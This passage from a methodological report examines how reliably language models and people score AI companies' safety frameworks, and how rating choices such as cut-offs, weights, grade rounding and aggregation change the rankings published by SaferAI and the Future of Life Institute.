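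Three reliability checks followed, all with Claude models. In the first, the same model coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing any earlier codes. The runs agreed closely with one another, but they used "partially announced" far more often than Zhu had. Their alpha against Zhu's announcement codes was only 0.69 to 0.71. Zhu reread the 249 rows where any run differed from the existing codes, using four interpretive rules fixed in advance. Under one rule, a general mention counts only if it is specific enough for a reader to find the affected commitments.

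The rereading lowered the strict rate from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 32%. Without this check, the paper would have reported that companies gave no hint of more than half of their material changes.

For the second check, fresh instances of the same model coded the 249 disputed rows without seeing Zhu's codes. Their codes matched the reread codes for 93% of judgements about whether a change was material (alpha 0.43), 83% about the type of change (alpha 0.78) and 75% of announcement codes (alpha 0.61). The first alpha is low despite 93% agreement because of the prevalence problem. Nearly all the disputed rows were material, so chance alone would produce about 87% agreement. Zhu reviewed the 92 rows that had at least one disagreement and changed 37 of them. The lenient rate fell from 32% to 30%, and the strict rate didn't change.

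The third check used two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, on a sample of fifty rows. They matched the final codes almost perfectly on whether a change was material and on its type. On the 33 rows that required a choice between announced, partially announced and silent, alpha was 0.59 for Opus and 0.60 for Sonnet, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.3 to 0.8. Zhu did not change the codes after this check.

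| Comparison | Rows | Alpha: material or not | Alpha: type of change | Alpha: announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of one model, with each other | 710 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Blind re-coding, with the reread codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5, with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with the final codes | 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5, with Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

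The announcement column leaves out rows where there was nothing to decide, such as unchanged commitments. Including them raises the first figure to 0.86.

Most of the disagreements in the third check were about whether a change was fully or partially announced. When the question was only whether the account pointed to the change at all, both Opus and Sonnet agreed with the final codes on 94% of the rows. The totals were also fairly close. On the same sample, the strict rate was 52% with one model and 55% with the other, compared with 58% with the final codes.

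### What the three checks leave open

The finding that most changes weaken a commitment is fairly reliable, because the coders agreed well on the type of change. The finding that companies are quieter about weakenings than strengthenings is much less reliable. Under the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finding therefore depends on the line between full and partial announcement, which is where the coders disagreed most.

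After the rereading, alpha between the three runs and the announcement codes rose from about 0.70 to 0.85. The rise isn't independent evidence that the codes are right, because Zhu revised them after seeing where the runs disagreed. Nobody reread the other 461 rows, on which all three runs had matched the existing codes, so the procedure would have missed any sentence that the model and Zhu had misread in the same way.

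Zhu says the study's most serious limitation is that it had no human coder independent of the author. The same person wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. Zhu concedes that the checks test whether coders apply the codebook consistently, but not whether the coding is independent of the hypothesis. The paper's one reassurance, that the first round of corrections "ran against the strict finding", doesn't fit its own definitions. Moving 46 rows from silent to partially announced lowered only the lenient rate, because the strict reading counts both categories as silent. Moving another eight from announced to partially announced raised the strict rate.

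All the model coders were made by Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's strict rates, 56% and 67%, are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Using a model from another company would have been a better test.

### Four kinds of agreement

Studies that use models as raters often report "agreement" without making clear who agreed with whom. Four different comparisons go by that name:

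| Comparison | What high agreement shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself | The scores are stable | A misreading that recurs in every run |
| A model with a related model | The scores don't depend on one version | A misreading that both models share |
| A model with a person | The model can reproduce that person's scores | Errors they share, and the person's own quirks |
| Two people | The rubric leads different people to similar scores | Errors that both people make |

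Zhu's first two checks rerun one model, and the third adds related models. The comparisons with the final codes come closest to testing a model against a person, but those codes began as a model's output. The study doesn't compare two human coders, so it is unclear whether an alpha of 0.60 on the announcement codes is poor or about as good as people would manage.

Near-copies of one rater can agree almost perfectly. Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, scored 353 sentences from UNICEF's guidance on AI and children for gaps such as missing evidence or unclear responsibilities. The three "coders" were sets of rules with strict, moderate and loose thresholds. Alpha ranged from 0.932 to 1.0 across the five scores, and on the one score where it reached 1.0, moving from strict to loose thresholds didn't change any results. If the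 rules failed to recognise an unusually worded safeguard, all three coders would probably miss it.

Meng also compared the scores with how often three outside documents mentioned auditing and accountability for each of UNICEF's ten requirements. The correlations were 0.214 and 0.395, which Meng describes as relatively weak and exploratory. With only ten requirements, either correlation could be due to chance.

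Opus and Sonnet differ from each other more than Meng's three sets of rules do, but they seem to have disagreed with Zhu's codes on mostly the same rows. Each model's announcement code differed from Zhu's on about 8 of the 33 rows. An alpha of 0.79 between the models implies that they disagreed with each other on only about four rows, so at least six of each model's eight disagreements with Zhu must have been on the same rows. Independent errors would coincide on about two. The models may have been right on those rows and Zhu wrong, but either way, the second model added little information to the first.

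Shared errors also limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Using models from different companies should help, although they can differ in severity just as people do. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score 34 files of instructions for AI coding agents. All three models gave their lowest scores to the same criterion, but their average totals were 2.24, 2.51 and 3.68 out of 5. The Anthropic model scored half the files below 2.5, while the Google model scored only 15% below it. Zietsman argues that these differences don't threaten validity because the overall pattern was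 stable. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the weakest criterion, but anyone using 2.5 as a pass mark would get very different results from the Anthropic and Google models.

### Models compared with people

No published test appears to compare language models with independent human raters on companies' safety frameworks. The closest evidence, from other policy and compliance documents, is mixed.

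*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares documents such as government strategies and research agendas. Five models rated how similar two documents were on 15 topics, from 0 for mostly different to 5 for nearly identical. Three AI safety researchers did the same for two pairs of documents. On average, a model's score differed from a researcher's by 1 to 2 points.

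In their published scores, the researchers also differed from one another by an average of 0.78 points. Some of the gap between models and researchers is therefore ordinary disagreement, but the models were clearly further from the researchers than the researchers were from each other. Semitsu and colleagues think this is probably because the prompts contained no detailed rubric or worked examples. They recommend using the models to draft comparisons for people to review. The test was small and used five open-weight models, so stronger models with a detailed rubric might do better.

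A larger test gave more encouraging results. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used 120 fictional excerpts from the technical documents that companies must keep under the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training and ten models rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the AI system it described was to comply. Weighted kappa between a model's scores and the median human scores ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts.

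The human raters' alpha of 0.651 is not a fair baseline for Gemini, because Gemini was compared with the median of three people's scores, which is easier to match than one person's score. By the reasoning behind the Spearman-Brown formula, another person from the same pool would agree with the average of three others at about 0.74. Five of the ten models did better than that, so the best of them probably match this group's judgements at least as well as another member would.

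However, the excerpts may have been easier to judge than real documents, because another model wrote them with instructions to comply with or breach a particular article. Some models also scored too generously. o3 mini scored above the median human score on 54% of the excerpts and below it on only 2%. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o, which was also too generous, to be "harsh" and "critical", its bias shrank but its agreement with the human scores got worse.

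### How the choice of sample can flatter a model

Even a comparison with human raters can mislead if the model's own labels determine which cases the humans check. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a model to code survey answers for whether the writer already had a settled view on an issue. Only about 10% did, so the researchers took 100 answers at random and added 100 chosen partly by the labels the model gave with an earlier version of the prompt. Two people coded all 200 without seeing the model's labels.

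Across all 200 answers, kappa between the model and the two people was 0.91 and 0.80. On the 100 random answers, it was only 0.71 and 0.66. The prevalence problem can't fully explain this fall, because kappa between the two people hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.80. The number of disagreements shows the difference more directly:

| Pair | Disagreements in 100 random answers | Disagreements in 100 selected answers |
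|---|---|---|
| Rater A and Rater B | 4 | 11 |
| Model and Rater A | 5 | 3 |
| Model and Rater B | 7 | 10 |

The model matched Rater A far better than Rater B did on the selected answers, but slightly worse on the random ones. Rater A had written the model's prompt, which may explain why the model agreed more with A than with B. The samples are small and the confidence intervals for the random answers are wide (0.39 to 0.93 for the model and Rater A), so the fall in kappa could partly be due to chance.

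There is good reason to expect this kind of inflation, though. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences in a framework are commitments, and a model finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 10 other sentences. If a person checks 50 flagged sentences and 50 unflagged ones, they will see about 44 commitments that the model found and only one or two that it missed. The model will seem to have found 96% of the commitments when it found 70%, because all of its misses are among the 920 unflagged sentences and the person checked only 50 of those.

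### Where a model helps and what people need to check

A model is most useful for finding passages. It can search a long framework for every sentence about external testing, and a simple text comparison can confirm that each quotation appears in the framework. A person still has to read the passages in context. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* that models sometimes apply a code just because a prominent word appears. A framework that says only that the company may consider external audits could get too much credit this way.

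Models are also good at flagging scores that may be wrong. In Zhu's study, the three repeated runs flagged 249 rows, and Zhu changed the announcement code on 125 of them. The earlier spot check of 45 rows had led to one change. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rules were clearer by the time of the rereading, but disagreement with a model was a much better way to find codes that needed changing. An assessor like SaferAI could have a model score all 780 items and send the disagreements to a person who doesn't know which score came from the model.

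Before a model's scores are used in a published result, at least two people should independently score a random sample without seeing the model's output. The sample needs to include items on which the model found nothing. If high scores are rare, the assessor can add more high-scoring items, but should report results for the random items separately, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. At least one of the people scoring should have had no part in writing the rubric or the prompt.

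The assessor can then check whether the model agrees with each person as closely as the two people agree with each other, and whether it is stricter or more lenient overall or with particular companies. The sample should be larger for judgements where an error would matter most, which for a safety framework might include whether the company has promised to halt development. Marston and colleagues tested 46 models and recommend concentrating human oversight where errors would matter most. Some of the models matched experienced coders overall but varied in how well they recognised indirect statements and safety concerns.

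These results apply only to the model and instructions that the assessor tested. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use models as judges, includes the model's version and the structure of its prompt. If either changes, the assessor should repeat the comparison with human raters, because a difference between this year's scores and last year's could come from the model rater instead of the frameworks.

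## How much do results depend on cut-offs, weights and units of counting?

Two assessors can agree on every individual score and still publish different results, because they also have to turn the scores into a percentage, a grade or a ranking. A sensitivity check repeats that calculation with other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds. The main choices to vary are these:

| Choice | An alternative to try |
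|---|---|
| Line between "met" and "not met" | Require every item on a checklist instead of most of them |
| Value of partial credit | Give a quarter of a point for "maybe" instead of half |
| Unit of counting | Count risk domains instead of single criteria |
| Weights | Count governance for 15% of the total instead of 25% |
| Way of combining scores | Multiply the dimensions instead of adding them |
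| Grade boundaries | Round to the nearest grade instead of down |
| What to include | Leave out one criterion, one company or one rater |

### Cut-offs and partial credit

Changing the cut-off can reorder a ranking even if the scores stay the same. In their study of medical answers, Maurya and colleagues count an answer as correct if it scores at least 80% and as incorrect if it scores below 45%. The order of the top five models depends on which cut-off a reader uses.

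| Model | Mean score | Answers scoring at least 80% | Answers scoring at least 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 35.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 22.7% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.8% | 21.3% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 64.7% | 25.5% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 63.6% | 15.0% | 91.4% |

Gemini ranks second with the higher cut-off and fifth with the lower one, while o3 ranks fifth and second. Gemini gave more excellent answers and more bad ones, and o3's answers varied less in quality. The same could happen with safety frameworks. A high cut-off favours a company that treats a few subjects thoroughly over one that writes a little about everything, and a low cut-off does the reverse.

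A cut-off can also be stricter than it looks when there are few criteria. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that build web applications. An application passes a core task if it meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of the task's criteria overall, and it succeeds only if it passes every core task. On a set of 30 problems, the average success rate was 58% with a cut-off of 75%, 51% with 80% and 45% with 90%. Most tasks have only a few criteria, so for 87% of core tasks a cut-off of 80% requires meeting every one. SaferAI's checklists are also short, and on a checklist with three items, any cut-off above 67% requires all three.

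The value of partial credit matters most when companies differ in how often they earn it. If a framework meets *m* of *n* criteria and partially meets *p*, and each partial one earns *c* points, then

score = (m + c × p) ÷ n

Suppose one framework meets 30 of 60 criteria and partly meets none, while another meets 20 and partly meets 24. If a partly met criterion earns half a point, the second framework leads by 53% to 50%. If it earns a quarter of a point, the second framework trails by 43% to 50%. The order changes at (30 − 20) ÷ 24, or about 0.42 of a point. An assessor can calculate this value for any two frameworks, and a reader can then decide whether a partly met criterion deserves more or less. In Zhu's study, the share of silent changes was 64% if partial announcements counted as silent and 30% if they did not.

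### What counts as one unit

Qiao and colleagues also report their main results in three units. On the 70 test problems, the agents' average score per task was 88%, but they passed 80% of core tasks and 52% of their applications succeeded. One failed core task barely lowers the average score but makes the whole application fail. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first by task score and third by the share of applications that succeeded.

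The parts of a safety framework depend on each other in a similar way. To control a risk, a company needs a threshold, a test that shows when a model has reached it, safeguards for that level and a commitment to stop if the safeguards fail. A framework with three of these four elements for every risk would score 75% if an assessor counted elements, but 0% if the assessor counted fully covered risks. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much the company has written, while the second measures whether any of its plans could work from start to finish.

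SaferAI's totals depend on whether weight is assigned by dimension or by criterion. Stelling and colleagues weight the four dimensions equally, however many criteria each contains. If each dimension were weighted by its number of criteria instead, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would grow from one percentage point to almost three, and Microsoft would pass Google DeepMind and come within 0.1 percentage points of Meta. These figures are approximate because they leave the weights within each dimension unchanged.

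### Grade boundaries in the AI Safety Index

In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, no company received an overall grade above C+, and three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated both findings. Both depend on how the institute converts numerical scores into letter grades.

The Future of Life Institute assigns a number to each grade, including 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It doesn't say how it grades a score that falls between two of these numbers, but the published grades imply that it rounds down. OpenAI got a C with 2.28, which is 0.02 below a C+. Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66, 0.04 below a B-, and xAI got an F with 0.65, 0.05 below a D-. All nine grades fit this rule, as do the seven that the institute published in July 2025, when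 xAI got a D rather than a D+ with 1.23.

For all nine companies, the average of the six published domain grades is lower than the overall score, by a mean of 0.2 points. This is as would be expected if the institute rounds domain grades down too.

Rounding to the nearest grade instead would change six of the nine grades:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
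| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would rise above C+, the current highest grade, and only one company would fail instead of three. That company, Mistral, would miss a D- by 0.02, because the midpoint between F and D- is 0.35. The midpoint is unusually low because the gap between F and D- is more than twice as wide as most other gaps between grades. If the pass mark were 0.55, half an ordinary step below a D-, two companies would fail. The institute's website lists only whole letters, with 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F, and rounding down on that scale would fail five. The number of failing companies could therefore be one, two, three or five without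 any change to the reviewers' grades.

The results also depend on which companies are included. Mistral is new in this edition, and the institute requires at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. If the institute had left out both Mistral and DeepSeek, the only failing company would have been American.

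The order of the companies doesn't depend on the rounding rule, and the declines of xAI and DeepSeek since the previous edition are too large for rounding to explain. Each had a D then, which means a score of at least 1.0, and Fortune (2025) reported that no company scored below a D-. OpenAI's score, however, may have dropped by as little as 0.02 when its grade fell from a C+ to a C, in an edition that added one reviewer and two indicators. Over the whole year its score rose from 2.10 to 2.28, but its grade was a C both times.

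Rounding down is defensible if a grade is meant to show that a company has fully reached a level, but it is a harsh way to summarise a panel's opinion. If seven reviewers graded a company in six domains and gave it 41 C+ grades and one C, its average would be 2.29 and its overall grade would be a C. Rounding to the nearest grade would describe the panel's view better. The bigger problem is that readers have to work out the rule for themselves, and the index is inconsistent. The text introducing the results gives OpenAI a C+ for its 2.28, but the table next to it gives a C.

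### How few grades would move OpenAI

The institute doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain. If all seven graded all six domains, OpenAI received 42 grades, and one reviewer raising one grade by a step, such as from C to C+, would raise its overall score by 0.3 ÷ 42, or about 0.007. OpenAI needs another 0.02 to reach a C+ overall, so three such changes would be enough, or four if the unrounded gap is slightly larger. If only four reviewers graded each domain, two changes would be enough.

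xAI's failing grade is just as fragile. Going from F to D- adds 0.7 to a reviewer's grade, so three of these changes out of 42 would raise xAI's score from 0.65 to the 0.70 it needs to pass.

Leaving out one reviewer could have the same effect. With seven reviewers, OpenAI's grade would rise to a C+ if the panel left out any one reviewer whose grades for it averaged 2.16 or lower. That is 0.12 below the panel's average, less than half a grade step, so at least one reviewer was probably that strict. The institute has the individual grades, so it could recalculate the results leaving out each reviewer in turn and report the range without revealing who gave which grade.

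Outsiders can roughly check the effect of leaving out a domain. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in existential safety, the weakest domain. With rounding down, a D+ means a score between 1.3 and 1.7. Without that domain, OpenAI's overall score would be between 2.40 and 2.48, a C+, and Anthropic's would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-. Readers who consider existential safety the most important domain will object to dropping it, perhaps rightly. But the finding that no company does better than a C+ depends heavily on this one domain out of six.

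### Reweighting SaferAI's scores

In SaferAI's 2025 results, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point. The two frameworks have different strengths:

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |

Anthropic's lead comes mainly from governance. On the other three dimensions, it averages 29.3% and OpenAI averages 32.7%. Let *g* be the weight of governance, and let the other three share the rest equally. The totals are then

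Anthropic = 49g + 29.3(1 − g)

OpenAI = 35g + 32.7(1 − g)

The two totals are equal when 14g = 3.33(1 − g), which gives g = 0.19. OpenAI leads if governance counts for less than about 19% of the total, compared with the 25% SaferAI gives it. The dimension scores are whole percentages, so the true threshold may be a couple of percentage points higher or lower.

Governance also had a different first scorer from the other dimensions. If that person read Anthropic's governance commitments a little more favourably than OpenAI's, the ranking could be wrong. The two companies would tie if Anthropic's lead on governance were 10 points instead of 14.

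Small disagreements on individual criteria could also close the gap. With 65 criteria, the average weight is about 1.5%, so a one-step (25-point) change in a score moves the total by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes in OpenAI's favour, among the two companies' 130 scores, would put it ahead. A single step on the most heavily weighted criterion, which counts for 5%, would be enough, because it changes the total by 1.25 points.

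The next table shows each company's rank when one dimension is left out and the other three count equally. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Company | All four | Without identification | Without analysis | Without treatment | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3= |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3= |
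| Microsoft | 6= | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7= |
| Amazon | 6= | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| xAI | 8= | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7= |
| NVIDIA | 8= | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10= | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver | 11 | 10= | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |

Anthropic and OpenAI always take the top two places, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always take the bottom three. The middle ranks vary much more, with Microsoft ranging from fourth to ninth and xAI from fifth to ninth. G42 loses third place only when governance is removed, but a lower weight for governance would have the same effect. Meta would overtake G42 if governance counted for less than about 14%, and Google DeepMind would follow at about 12%.

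Some comparisons between companies hold under any weights. Anthropic scores higher than G42 on all four dimensions, so no set of weights can put G42 ahead. In 33 of the 66 possible pairs of companies, one company scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Readers who accept the scores can trust the order of these pairs even if they disagree with SaferAI about which dimensions matter most.

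For the other pairs, the size of the gap is a poor predictor of how stable the order is. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point and Meta leads Google DeepMind by the same margin, but if every possible set of four weights is equally likely, Anthropic comes out ahead in 57% of cases and Meta in 70%. Meta beats Google DeepMind on three dimensions, and Anthropic beats OpenAI on two.

### Adding or multiplying

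Multiplying the scores for each dimension, as Alaga and colleagues suggest for their three categories, makes it harder for a company to offset a weak score with a strong one. The usual method is to take the geometric mean, which for SaferAI's four scores is the fourth root of their product. OpenAI then leads with 33.0% to Anthropic's 32.4%, because OpenAI's scores are more even.

A stricter approach counts only how many dimensions each company wins, regardless of margin. Anthropic and OpenAI then tie at two each. So with equal weights, Anthropic leads, trails or ties depending on how the assessor combines the same dimension scores.

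Statisticians have studied this problem for decades because governments and international organisations use similar scores to rank countries. The main guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre. Its running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. With equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries when the indicators are added, ninth under pairwise comparison and sixteenth when they are multiplied. Belgium ranks fourteenth, seventeenth and ninth under the same three methods.

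### Varying all the choices at once

Changing one choice at a time can miss problems that appear only when two choices change together. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed examining the whole range of results that an indicator's uncertain choices could produce, and all three helped to write the OECD's handbook. The method works like this:

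1. List every choice that could reasonably have gone another way, with the options for each.
2. Pick one option for each choice at random.
3. Recalculate the scores and rank everyone again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Report each country's median rank and the range that remains after removing the lowest 5% and highest 5% of its ranks.

The handbook tests the Technology Achievement Index by varying how the indicators are put on a common scale, which indicator (if any) is left out, how they are combined, which of three weighting methods is used and which of 20 experts supplies the weights. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank. Those in the middle moved most and those at the top and bottom moved little, as in the table for SaferAI. The handbook concludes that the index isn't a robust measure of technological achievement if these options reflect real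 disagreement among experts.

The same analysis can show which choices matter. The weighting method explained only 4% of the variation in the average shift by itself, but 33% once its combinations with other choices were included. Testing the weighting method alone would therefore have made it seem unimportant. The Netherlands, for example, did well when one weighting method was used with multiplication and badly when another was used with pairwise comparison.

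An assessor, or an outsider using the published scores and weights, could test how much SaferAI's results change by varying the dimension weights, the way the dimensions are combined and the criteria included, and by randomly moving some scores up or down a step. Reporting G42 as "third, with a range from third to fifth" would be more honest than reporting it as "third".

The ranges depend on which options the analyst tests. Including absurd weights can make any ranking look fragile, while testing only tiny changes can make it look solid. In the handbook's analysis, the ranks became much more stable under the assumption that everyone had agreed to add the indicators together. An assessor should therefore vary only the choices on which informed people disagree, and explain why the others are fixed.

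### Stable ranks with unstable scores

Raters can disagree on many individual scores and still produce similar rankings. In a study by Maurya and colleagues, two language models graded medical answers from 22 models. The two graders gave the same label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) only 51.6% of the time, but their rankings of the 22 models had a correlation of 0.916, where 1 would mean identical order.

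This was possible because random errors largely cancelled out over about 141 answers per model, any difference in the graders' overall strictness did not change the models' order, and the models' averages varied widely, from 35% to 72%.

A stable ranking may not separate close competitors, and it doesn't justify a pass mark. With 22 models, a correlation of 0.916 still allows a typical difference of two or three places, and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were only 0.3 points apart. A stricter grader could also fail half the companies without changing their order.

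A ranking can also change when the totals barely do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals on SaferAI's rubric are so close that moving a few scores by one step could reverse their order. Assessors should therefore check how sensitive their specific claim is, whether it is a rank, a grade or the number of companies that failed.

### Why choices should come before scores

Seven choices with two defensible options each give 128 ways to produce a result. An assessor who sees the scores before choosing can end up with the version that makes the best headline, without meaning to mislead. For example, an assessor who already believes the industry is doing badly may find a cut-off that fails three companies more sensible than one that fails a single company.

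Qiao and colleagues avoided this by choosing the 80% cut-off on 30 problems and fixing it, along with the reporting rules, before evaluating the agents on the other 70. There are too few safety frameworks to set some aside, but assessors could try out their cut-offs and weights on the superseded 2024 and 2025 versions, publish the rules and then score the current versions.

A rule chosen in advance can still be flawed, and an assessor may notice only after scoring begins. It is then better to correct the rule and publish the results under both versions. Keeping a rule from an earlier edition offers some of the same protection as choosing one in advance. The Future of Life Institute was already rounding down in July 2025, so it can't have adopted the practice to produce three failing grades in 2026. If it now switched to rounding to the nearest grade, it would have to convert the older grades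 as well, and neither of the two companies that failed in July 2025 would still fail.

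## Can raters agree and still measure the wrong thing?

A score that barely moves when the rater, the weights or the cut-offs change may still measure something other than safety. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "An independent third party will audit our compliance with this policy every year." If a criterion asks whether the company commits to external audits, two raters can agree on full marks without knowing whether the auditor understands AI, can see internal test results or depends on the company for most of its income. The company would get the same score if it hired a firm that only checks whether the right forms exist.

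The promise could refer to an audit at any of the four levels of assurance described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

Adding raters wouldn't help, because they would all read the same sentence. Caban writes, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Caban lists several kinds of evidence that a score is valid. Its criteria should cover the whole subject, not just the parts that are easy to score. The score should correlate with an outside measure, such as how a company later behaves. It should also agree with other measures of the same thing, and not with unrelated ones, such as document length.

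### What a framework score leaves out

SaferAI's criteria mostly reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is good, so they can miss weaknesses like the one that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw in Meta's 2025 framework. The reviewers praised the framework's thresholds for referring to real outcomes, but thought it set the trigger for safeguards too high.

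A framework score also can't show whether a company keeps its promises. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments. xAI's framework was still a draft then. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's specific capability thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, no longer included the draft's capability thresholds. Someone comparing the two texts could see that the thresholds had been removed, but would need test results to know that a model had already exceeded some of them.

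Some companies may also do more than they publish. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies no points for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. A zero can mean that a company does nothing or that it has published nothing, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons for not publishing more. The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty. It can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which is easier to find out but is a different subject.

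These errors don't cancel out, because a careful company that publishes little will score too low and a careless one that writes well will score too high.

### SaferAI's case for scoring the text alone

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores can be too high or too low, but argue that the criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. They regard the legal liability that detailed promises may create as part of the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. A low score therefore means that the framework, "taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management".

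Scoring only the published text works best for a commitment to halt development, because outsiders can't hold a company to a pause it privately intends but hasn't announced. The case is weaker for testing, where the framework is only a prediction of what the company will do and a report on an actual model is better evidence. It is weakest for security, because publishing a detailed account of how a company detects insider threats could help an insider avoid detection.

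SaferAI's scores are therefore a reasonable measure of how far a company has publicly committed itself, but a much less certain measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could achieve "a substantial safety improvement" by adopting the best of one another's provisions, but they assume, without testing it, that better frameworks go with lower risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that even effective safeguards don't ensure safety, since developers differ in whether and how they use them.

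The Future of Life Institute went further in 2026 and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on a contrast between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies act in business and respond to legislation. This contrast is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the companies followed their frameworks.

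### Narrow criteria and broad judgements

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no indicators because narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion. They concede that such indicators are "potentially reductive". For audits, the choice might look like this:

| Question for the rater | Ease of agreement | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework mention external audits? | Very easy | The company knows about audits |
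| Does it promise one every year? | Easy | Outsiders can check whether one took place |
| Does it bar auditors with financial ties to the company? | Fairly easy | One threat to independence is smaller |
| Would the audit find a serious failure? | Hard | The audit is worth having |

A standard formula from test theory shows what is at stake:

correlation of a score with what matters = correlation of an error-free score × √reliability

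Suppose raters score the narrow question with a reliability of 0.95, but even a score free of rater error would correlate only 0.30 with audit quality. The actual score's correlation with quality is 0.30 × √0.95, or 0.29. Suppose the broad question has a reliability of only 0.50, but a score free of rater error would correlate 0.70 with quality. The actual score's correlation is 0.70 × √0.50, or 0.49. The broad question's score is therefore more useful despite being less reliable, and averaging four raters would raise its correlation with quality to 0.63.

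These figures are invented. A broad question can also be worse on both counts if raters guess. An outsider who has only the framework has little basis for judging whether an audit would find a serious failure. The third question in the table is often a better choice because it is narrow enough to check and has some bearing on quality. Brundage and colleagues suggest several similar questions, such as whether auditors must disclose financial relationships and whether they must wait before moving between the company and the audit firm.

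### Three assessments of Meta and Google DeepMind

If several assessments measure the same thing well, they should rank companies in roughly the same order. These assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. The July copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) gives Google DeepMind 21%, one point more than the version that Stelling and colleagues cite. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 report is the best comparison because its reviewers assessed nearly the same versions of the frameworks as SaferAI.

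| Assessment | Main subject | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of the framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | What the company does about extreme risks | 21% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025, overall | Six domains of company conduct | 2.08 (C) | 1.10 (D) |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025, frameworks only | The framework, graded by a panel | 2.45 (C+) | 1.62 (D+) |

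Companies that score well in one assessment still tend to score well in another. SaferAI's totals have a correlation of about 0.76 with AI Lab Watch's across the six companies that both cover, and about 0.79 with the institute's framework grades across the five companies with frameworks in its report. With so few companies, either correlation could be very different in a larger group.

### How researchers split disagreement between ratings

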